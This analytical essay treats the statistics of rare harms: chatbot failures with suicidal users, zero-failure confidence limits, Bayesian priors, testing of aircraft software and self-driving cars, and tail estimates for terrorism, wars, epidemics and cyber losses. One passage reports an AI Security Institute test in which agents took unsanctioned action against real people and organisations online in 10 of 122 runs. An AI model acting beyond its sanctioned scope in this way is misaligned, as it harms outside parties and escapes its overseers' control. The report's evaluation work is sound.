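For the main estimate, they started from the number of people who used ChatGPT each week, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of users were American, and ChatGPT had between 60% and 75% of the traffic to the main chatbots. This implies that the number of Americans using any chatbot in a given week rose from 34 million to 243 million. They multiplied these weekly numbers by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. Summed over each year, this gives an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

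They inferred from OpenAI's test results that the chatbot replied badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. That gives an estimate of about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore grew 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but the 0.55 is correct.

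They then allowed for error by treating each harm estimate as accurate to within a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5. A simulation drew random values from these ranges and classified each draw. The weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. With these inputs, harm per exposure falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws and rises by more than that in about 14%. The framework subtracts the second figure from the first and counts only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable. This rule is cautious, and the weights are not the probabilities of each trend.

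The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad replies. If the estimated number of users is too high, both estimates are too high by the same proportion, and the error cancels when harm is divided by exposure. The fall to 0.55 therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shares of 60%, 20% and 8%.

Those shares are the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It repeated the warning in an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, explaining that it had built new tests around cases its existing models got wrong. Applying 60% to every conversation about suicide probably overstates the harm, perhaps by a lot.

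The direction of the trend is better supported. OpenAI also estimated that its updates to GPT-5 since August 2025 had cut bad replies about self-harm by 65% by late October, close to the 60% drop from 20% to 8%. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a comparison over time is more reliable than either estimate alone because a constant bias cancels out. This result fits their argument, but it covers one company for about two months.

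### The 2025 estimate as two bounds

The figure of 4 million can be turned into a range by varying its two main inputs. The estimated user numbers imply about 8 billion user-weeks in 2025, where one American using a chatbot in one week counts as one. The calculation is then

harmful conversations = 8 billion × share of users affected × share of conversations with a bad reply.

OpenAI says it had to accept some false positives in its 0.15% estimate to detect a useful fraction of the real cases, but it gives no error rates. If half of the users it counted were not at risk and it missed nobody, the rate would be 0.075%, which is the optimistic bound. If everyone it counted was at risk but it found only half of the users at risk, the rate would be 0.3%, which is the pessimistic bound.

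The share of bad replies is much less certain. Anthropic reports that in its tests, Claude Opus 4.1 responded inappropriately to 3% of single messages involving clear risk, but in 44% of longer conversations. It did so in 64% of cases when Anthropic had it continue real conversations that an older model had sometimes handled badly. Newer Claude models failed on about 1% of the single messages.

An optimistic bound could use that 1%, assuming that ordinary conversations are as easy to handle as the single messages and that every chatbot is as good as the newer Claude models. A pessimistic bound could use 60%, assuming that ordinary conversations are as hard as OpenAI's test cases and that chatbots did not improve during the year.

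| Input varied | Optimistic bound | Pessimistic bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users affected (0.075% to 0.3%) | 2 million | 8 million | 4 |
| Share with a bad reply (1% to 60%) | 120,000 | 7.2 million | 60 |
| Both | 60,000 | 14.4 million | 240 |

The share of bad replies affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 60. When both inputs vary, the range is too wide for the framework's two-orders-of-magnitude rule, so an analyst who applied the rule would publish nothing. Yet even the optimistic bound of 60,000 is thousands of times the number of individual cases in either database.

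A company with access to real conversations about suicide could narrow the range with little effort by grading a random sample. If it graded 1,000 conversations and found bad replies in 10%, the sampling error would be about two percentage points either way. Grading would add some error too, since clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Both bounds also assume that OpenAI's figure for affected users applies to all chatbots. The figure may not hold for companion apps such as Character.AI, which had about 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers. Most of the widely reported suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a part involved teenagers.

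### Rates from real conversations

These are serious individual harms, not catastrophes. A bad reply to someone considering suicide may contribute to a death, but it can't kill thousands of people at once. The same is true of the other harms developers have measured in real conversations, and whether any of them are warning signs of larger harms is a separate question.

Sharma and colleagues provide the most fully documented rates, finding severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of Claude conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

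They checked both steps against human ratings. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. If it lost 10% of the severe cases, the corrected rate would be about 0.084%. The second model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but a model that rated every moderate case as severe would also meet that standard. Severe cases are so rare that even a few such mistakes per thousand conversations could account for the whole figure.

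Actual harm was harder to detect. The model checked for signs of false beliefs and for signs that users regretted following Claude's advice. Some users had sent messages that Claude had drafted and later complained that the words weren't really theirs. Sharma and colleagues found that users had taken actions of this general kind, against their own values, in 0.018% of conversations. They detected no cases in which a user had adopted a moral judgement at odds with their own values.

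OpenAI has measured a wider range of misbehaviour, using a language model to grade replies in 19 categories, according to its alignment blog. It estimated production rates from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. A sample of 200,000 is large enough to detect fairly rare problems, but it would have an 82% chance of containing no example of an event that occurs once in a million conversations.

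*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It excludes business customers, users who did not allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also excludes temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat, so the excluded conversations could be worse than the rest. Unless we make an assumption about them, they widen the range in the same way as the unreadable sessions in the log.

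Outsiders can rarely check these figures. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and received only the aggregated answers. Anthropic acknowledges that misclassifications are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

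Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that the company's tool tends to overstate harm. If researchers ask Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will report one in every conversation, and it may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises researchers to estimate prevalence by sorting conversations into fixed categories, as Sharma and colleagues did, rather than relying on the groups that the tool forms from open-ended answers. The pilot excluded business customers and people who use Claude through its programming interface, so its data do not cover the automated systems that companies build on Claude.

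## What does a run of tests without a failure show?

If an evaluator grades 200,000 conversations with a chatbot and finds no instance of a particular dangerous reply, the observed harm rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The textbook margin of error can't show how much higher, because it is also zero when the observed rate is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper for emergency doctors, warned that the common approximate methods do not work in this case.

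A better method is to work out how high the true rate could be before a clean run became surprising. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure, so 3/n is the 95% upper confidence limit. For 200,000 clean conversations, the limit is 15 per million. As with any confidence interval, the 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit.

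To exclude a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 3 million independent trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the number rises to 4.6 million. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million trials for 95% confidence.

Doctors know the rule from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells its main example. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent had caused none in its first 167 patients. The upper confidence limit is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the risk of the old agent. Even if the two agents were equally risky, the chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients would be 78%. Showing that the new agent is no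 worse would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to apply the 3/n rule whenever they read that an operation had no complications in more than 30 patients. In smaller samples 3/n is too high, so it's better to solve the equation exactly.

The same equation shows that a short record provides little information about a tail-dominated harm. In the earlier example, an event costing $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. After ten years without one, the upper confidence limit on that chance is 26% a year, which implies an expected cost of up to $26 billion a year, when the true figure is $100 million. Excluding a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an event.

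### Ten failures in 122 runs

When a test does produce failures, the evaluator can calculate an exact binomial interval. The chance of exactly i failures in n trials is

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. For a 95% interval after k failures, the upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. The lower end is the value at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance.

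The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published counts of this kind in its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of its 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. That is 8.2% of runs, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%.

The interval describes AISI's test conditions, which differed from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

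The interval is also hard to interpret for the test itself. AISI used seven models, and the counts imply that 9 of the 10 runs came from the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. One came from the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none from the 44 with the other five models. The overall 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model. The runs weren't independent either, because some agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online.

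### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian analyst combines the test results with a prior, and after a run without failures the choice of prior can matter more than the data. The oldest approach is Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession, which assumes that every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the test. After k failures in n trials, the estimated chance of failure on the next trial is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no failures, the estimate is about 1/n, and the 95% limit is almost the same as under the rule of three.

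The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. With no failures, it halves the estimate to about 0.5/n and lowers the 95% limit to about 1.9/n. An evaluator could therefore claim a rate below one in a million after 1.9 million clean trials instead of 3 million, just by switching to this prior.

Winkler and colleagues dislike both defaults because they put half their weight on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent. They suggest a prior that draws on experience with the old agent. Its average is 0.15%, and it gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. The results for the same 167 patients differ widely:

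| Method | Estimated risk | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 0% | 1.8% |
| Uniform prior (Laplace) | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Prior based on the old agent | 0.022% | 0.11% |

Winkler and colleagues are right that an analyst should use what is already known, but their prior shows how easily this can go wrong. Many prior curves fit their two statements about the old agent. The one they chose also implies an even chance that the new agent harms fewer than two patients in a billion, which few doctors would believe. Because of this, 167 patients were enough to cut the estimated risk from 0.15% to 0.022%.

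Their other example shows that a high estimate isn't always the cautious one. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the researchers, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. If the researchers had used that limit as the rate, they would have put Casey's chance of having the disorder at about 2%. Their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, put her chance at 5.3%, so the higher false-positive rate would have made her risk look smaller.

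### Aircraft and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into the limits of testing when computers began to control aircraft. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

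In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

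Some engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by tracking how quickly a program improved as they removed its bugs, then extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. They found that the last bug engineers would have to remove for a program to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to show up.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

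A chatbot is easier to test than a flight computer in one respect, because a company can run many thousands of conversations at once. Three million trials are feasible, but someone also has to decide whether each output is a failure. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

The best-known calculation for self-driving cars is from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reproduces its results. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as they were. RAND calculated that showing a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, in a test that allows for some fatalities, would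 take about 5 billion miles.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US driverless cars covered 187 million miles in 2025. At that rate, the cars could now cover the smaller distance in about a year and a half, while the larger one would take about 27 years.

### The most pessimistic prior

Zhao and colleagues argue that an assessor who writes down a complete prior nearly always adds assumptions that the evidence doesn't support, as happened with the contrast agent. In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is no higher than ε", where ε is the developers' target. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

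For a clean run, the most pessimistic prior puts all its weight on two rates. The 90% goes on ε itself, the highest rate that the stated belief allows. The other 10% goes just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to exclude, because a system with a much higher rate would soon have failed and given itself away. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence in the target, the confidence that the rate is below p after n clean trials is at least

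θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a fleet whose developers aim to be 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as humans, which means odds of 19 to 1. If the assessor starts 90% confident that the developers have met their target, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to roughly double. That takes 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million. The formula gives 273 million for an assessor who starts at 50%, almost the same as RAND's 275 million.

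The lower figure depends mostly on the initial belief. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a fatality, so passing this test is weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They add that nobody can yet prove that a machine-learning system's design is correct. It's hard to see what would justify the same confidence in a chatbot.

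The method requires more miles if fatalities occur. With 43 fatalities, roughly the number to expect over RAND's 5 billion miles, the assessor who started at 90% would need 79 billion miles to support the same claim. No amount of driving without a fatality will support a claim that the cars are safer than the original target, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

The most pessimistic prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected number of failures. Zhao and colleagues warn that answering one question with the prior meant for the other makes the answer too optimistic.

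### When the trials are linked

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but failures often come in bursts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which λ is the chance that a failure is followed by another. If λ is 0.9, the average burst is ten failures long. For the same overall failure rate, bursts are a tenth as common as isolated failures would be, so a run of tests is much more likely to miss them.

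In this model, a clean run of n trials is worth only about n × (1 − λ) independent ones when failures are rare:

| Average burst | Effective size of 3 million clean trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 3 million | 1 per million |
| 10 | 300,000 | 10 per million |
| 100 | 30,000 | 100 per million |

An evaluator who tests a thousand variations of each prompt may have this problem, because a model that handles one version safely will probably handle most of the others safely too.

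A long run without failures can make an assessor less confident. Suppose the assessor thinks the failure rate is probably about 1 in 100,000 but slightly suspects that the trials are linked. If the trials were independent, a system with that rate should have failed about ten times in a million trials. If it has not failed at all, the assessor has more reason to suspect a link, perhaps because the test cases are all easy or the checker is missing failures.

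Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor believes that the software may have no faults, but it can still level off short of certainty. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who is initially 70% confident that there are no faults, and 10% confident that failures cluster, may never get above 87.5%, however many tests pass without a failure. A few isolated failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that the trials are not all linked.

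### Missed failures, new inputs and new versions

If the checker catches only a share d of failures, the upper confidence limit rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). A checker that catches 1% of failures raises the limit a hundredfold, so 3 million trials with no detected failure exclude only rates above 1 in 10,000. The evaluator can estimate d by planting known failures among the outputs, although the checker may do better on these than on kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. In the record of human survival, d is zero for extinction because nobody would be left to record it.

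The test inputs must also resemble those in real use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that in 1993 nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose 3 million trials without a failure represent 99% of a chatbot's use, but the other 1% consists of long tasks that the evaluator never tested. Counting all of those tasks as failures, like the unreadable sessions in the log, gives a pessimistic bound of about 10,000 per million, compared with 1 per million for the tested part. Even when the inputs match, millions of users will eventually draw out rarer replies than any in the test, and the evaluator would have to forecast those.

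Developers also keep changing their systems. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a bad repair could do any amount of damage. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how far an assessor can rely on evidence from an earlier version of a system. Suppose the first version of a self-driving car has covered the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the second version is no worse, the second version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million clean miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the first version's 69 million because the assessor started out 90% confident that the first version had met its target and has no such direct belief about the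 second.

Releasing a system in stages can limit the danger while evidence builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme called "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe operation supports a conservative prediction about the next. Only a few cars are on the road early on, when the assessor knows least. This limits the expected number of accidents, but it protects much less against harm that comes mostly from rare, extreme events.

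## What can past disasters say about larger ones?

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often failures happen, whatever their size. The damage from a tail-dominated harm also depends on how bad the worst events can get, and these may be worse than anything on record. Extreme value theory extrapolates from recorded events to larger ones. The Netherlands applied it to sea levels when deciding how high to build its dykes, according to Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020).

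One approach divides the record into blocks, usually years, and keeps only the largest event in each. Under broad conditions, the distribution of these block maxima approaches a standard form, the generalised extreme value distribution, as the blocks get longer. The drawback is that the method discards data, since a year with three disasters contributes only the largest.

The other approach keeps every event above a threshold u. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved the theorem behind it, which *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) restates. If block maxima would settle into the standard form, then the events above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that one of them is larger than x is

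S(x) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how far a typical event exceeds the threshold. The shape parameter ξ sets how slowly the probability of larger events falls, and it is the same in both approaches. If ξ is negative, no event can be larger than u − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential curve, and very large events are extremely unlikely. If ξ is positive, there is no maximum. Far into the tail, an event ten times larger is 100 times less likely at ξ = 0.5, 10 times less likely at ξ = 1, and only 4.6 times less likely at ξ = 1.5.

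### How much depends on the shape parameter

Suppose an analyst studies disasters that kill more than 100 people, and the scale is also 100. The table gives the results for three values of ξ. The last column assumes that no disaster can kill more than 8 billion people, roughly the world's population.

| ξ | Chance of more than 1,000 deaths | Chance of more than a million deaths | Average deaths, no maximum | Average deaths, maximum of 8 billion |
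|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 4 in 100 million | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | infinite | 1,900 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 1 in 600 | infinite | 98,500 |

Raising ξ from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the chance of more than 1,000 deaths by 3, but it multiplies the chance of more than a million deaths by 2,500.

The average is infinite when ξ is 1 or more because the probability falls too slowly to offset the growing death toll. At ξ = 1 in this example, disasters that kill between 100 and 1,000 people add 230 deaths to the average. Those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 are a tenth as likely and ten times as deadly, so they add another 230, as does every tenfold band after that. Without a maximum size, there are infinitely many bands, so the total is infinite. An infinite expected loss cannot guide a decision, since it would justify any precaution at any price.

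Engineers often express the same curve as a return level, the size that events exceed once in T years on average. If λ events a year exceed the threshold, the return level is

u + (σ/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1].

With one disaster a year above the threshold, the 1,000-year disaster kills about 6,200 people at ξ = 0.5 and 100,000 at ξ = 1.

Estimating ξ takes a lot of data. Its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. If the true value is 1 and there are 50 events, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.55, which covers every row of the table. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 1,500 events.

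### The probability of an attack like 11 September

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York. The next largest attack in a RAND database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 was a set of truck bombings in Iraq that killed about 500. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether an attack as large as the one in New York was a statistical outlier.

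They removed it from the data and fitted curves to the attacks that had killed at least 10 people. They then calculated the chance that at least one of the 13,274 attacks would be that deadly. To allow for sampling error, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 datasets drawn at random from the recorded attacks, a method called the bootstrap.

They tried three kinds of curve. The first was a power law, a special case of the generalised Pareto distribution, and their fit corresponds to a ξ of about 0.71. The second was a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and the third was a stretched exponential. The last two eventually fall faster than any power law, but statistical tests didn't show which of the three fitted best.

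| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated from the data | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

Clauset and Woodard summarise this as 11% to 35% and conclude that the attack was not an outlier. That range covers only the four central estimates, so it leaves out sampling error. Including the intervals around those estimates widens the range to 6% to 67%.

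Even the wider range depends on the low threshold. Reich and Porter (2013), in their *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, fitted the full generalised Pareto distribution to the same data at three thresholds:

| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | ξ | Chance of an attack like 11 September | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 9% | 3% to 18% |
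| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 1% | 0% to 7% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | about 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

Ordinary events distort the fit if the threshold is too low, and too few events remain for a good estimate if it is too high. *Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging* (2025), a paper on insurance losses, calls the choice of threshold the main challenge of the method. Reich and Porter prefer a higher threshold for the terrorism data. They compare the problem to predicting tropical storms from records of thunderstorms, and doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 11 September.

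They have a point about the smaller attacks, but with their highest threshold, the curve gives the attack in New York almost no chance of happening. Removing the largest event also makes the tail look thinner, especially with only 33 others left. Either the curve is wrong, or the other 33 attacks are a poor guide to the process that produced the one in New York. In both cases, an analyst relying on that curve in 2000 would have had no warning.

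Combining different kinds of attack may also have lowered Clauset and Woodard's estimate. International attacks were 12% of the total but had a heavier tail, and modelling them alone gave a 48% chance of an attack like 11 September. The chance among all attacks must be at least as high, so the pooled estimates of 11% to 35% are hard to reconcile with that figure, although some of the intervals overlap. When Clauset and Woodard modelled each type of weapon separately, the estimate rose to 56%, with an interval of 34% to 84%.

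The intervals can be too narrow. In another *Discussion* of the paper, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. The method's 90% intervals contained that answer about 90% of the time in four set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in two others.

Forecasts are more uncertain because the number of future attacks is also unknown. Clauset and Woodard's estimates for 2012 to 2021 ranged from 4%, with the log-normal distribution and 400 attacks a year, to 94%, with the power law and 10,000 attacks a year.

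### Wars, epidemics and a finite maximum

Death tolls from wars appear to have an even heavier tail. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. For the 331 with more than 25,000 deaths, it estimates ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12. The 95% interval, about 1.26 to 1.74, is entirely above 1, so the average death toll would be infinite if nothing limited the size of a war.

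A war can't kill more people than are alive, which in 2015 was about 7.2 billion. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed each death toll y into

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)],

where L is the lowest toll they included and H is the world population. This hardly changes any recorded war. The Second World War, for example, goes from 73 million deaths to 73.4 million. But as y approaches 7.2 billion, z becomes infinitely large, so a distribution without a maximum can fit the transformed data. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to z and converted the result back into deaths, which gave a finite average that they call the shadow mean.

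With past wars scaled to today's population, the shadow mean for wars above the threshold was 37 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 18 million. Raising the maximum to 9 billion increased the shadow mean only to 40 million, so the exact maximum matters much less than having one at all.

Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC, 25 of which killed more than about 200,000 people. They estimated ξ at 1.62, but with so few events the standard error was 0.52. The 95% interval is about 0.6 to 2.6, which includes values that give a finite average. They put the shadow mean for the largest epidemics at 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. The 20.1 million seems too low, because their formula gives it only with a scale parameter adjusted to all 72 epidemics. With the scale parameter they fitted to the 25 largest, the formula gives about 57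 million.

Corral (2020) showed in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, fits the 72 epidemics well. Data he simulated from it produced the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average. The power law also changed as he raised the threshold, which shouldn't happen if it describes the whole tail. A power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

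As Corral says, 72 epidemics can't establish that the average death toll is infinite, but a finite average can still be very large. His log-normal distribution implies an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, and over half of that comes from epidemics with death tolls above the world population. Capping each death toll at the world population lowers the average to about 14 million, still nearly three times the recorded average of 4.9 million.

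### Can analysts pool events from different centuries?

These estimates treat ancient and modern events as draws from the same distribution. Critics questioned similar assumptions even in a paper covering four decades of terrorism. Paddock (2013), in the journal's *Editorial*, reports that discussants questioned whether attacks are independent and follow a single distribution. Cui and colleagues were wary of assuming the same distribution in every place and period. A further *Discussion* of the paper (2014) objected that the database defines terrorism so broadly that some entries are better called war crimes.

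Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge several of these problems in their data on wars. Historians group long series of conflicts under names such as the Mongol invasions, which creates very large events that may not have been single wars. Splitting them into 25-year periods would help, but the choice of 25 years is arbitrary. Death tolls are also unreliable. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but the true number could be a tenth of that.

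Scaling death tolls to today's population makes old events look much larger. The Antonine plague of the second century killed about 7.5 million people, which is equivalent to 283 million today. Scaling also affects the evidence on whether war has become rarer. Using unadjusted death tolls, wars that killed at least 5 million people started 93 years apart on average, which implies about a 52% chance of going 60 years without one. Adjusting for population shortens the average gap to 35 years and lowers that chance to 18%. Cirillo and Taleb use the unadjusted figure to argue that the decades since the Second World War don't show a decline in war.

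Cirillo and Taleb tested their estimate of ξ by randomly removing up to 10% of the larger conflicts, and it stayed above 1 in more than 99% of 100,000 trials. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few doubtful records. But every trial used the same centuries, so the test can't show that the past resembles the present. Because of vaccines and antibiotics, the old record may overstate the current risk from epidemics, and it may understate the risk from wars now that nuclear weapons exist. Cirillo and Taleb warn that people now have the technology to wipe out the entire population.

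### How the choices become bounds

An analyst can find optimistic and pessimistic bounds by repeating the calculation with every defensible threshold, curve and value of ξ, then reporting the lowest and highest results. For an attack like 11 September, this gives a range from about 0% to 84%. The optimistic bound assumes that only attacks with more than 100 deaths are informative and that one generalised Pareto distribution describes them. The pessimistic bound assumes that attacks with each type of weapon follow their own power law, and that these power laws still hold for attacks many times larger than those on record.

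The maximum size matters only when the tail is heavy. In the example with a threshold of 100 deaths, raising the maximum from 8 billion to 80 billion would not change the average at ξ = 0.5 but would roughly double it at ξ = 1.5. The maximum is harder to justify for money than for deaths, because the total value an event could destroy is harder to count than the number of people.

For expected harm, the pessimistic side of the range is usually wider. With ξ = 1 and a maximum of 8 billion deaths, the average is 1,900 deaths. Lowering ξ by 0.5 cuts the average to 300, a factor of about 6, while raising ξ by 0.5 increases it to 98,500, a factor of about 50. For the chance of exceeding a particular death toll, the pessimistic side can be narrower in relative terms. The chance of more than a million deaths falls by a factor of 2,500 when ξ is lowered by 0.5 and rises by a factor of 16 when ξ is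 raised by 0.5, though the rise is larger in absolute terms.

Short records make the problem worse. At ξ = 1, the average of a sample of 50 disasters would be below the true average of 1,900 deaths more than 90% of the time, because exceeding it would normally require a disaster with roughly 70,000 deaths or more. The data can rule out some thin tails, because those tails would make a few very large events too unlikely, but they contain no direct evidence about disasters larger than the largest one recorded.

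### Cyberattacks and AI

Of the losses with enough data to fit a curve, cyber losses are probably the most similar to AI losses. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and identify more than 150 events that each affected at least two organisations. Insurance limits and excesses hide the full economic loss, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year.

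Their power law corresponds to a ξ of about 1.35, which again implies an infinite average unless event size has a maximum. They estimate that an event 100 times larger than the MOVEit data breach, the biggest in their data, would happen once every 206 years on average. If MOVEit cost $2 billion, this would be a $200 billion loss. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across their 10,000 bootstrap datasets.

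Averaging return periods, as Henderson and colleagues do, makes large events look rarer than averaging frequencies would, even though they describe the exercise as worst-case. If half of the datasets gave one event in 50 years and the other half gave one in 362, the average return period would be 206 years, while the average frequency would be one event in 88 years.

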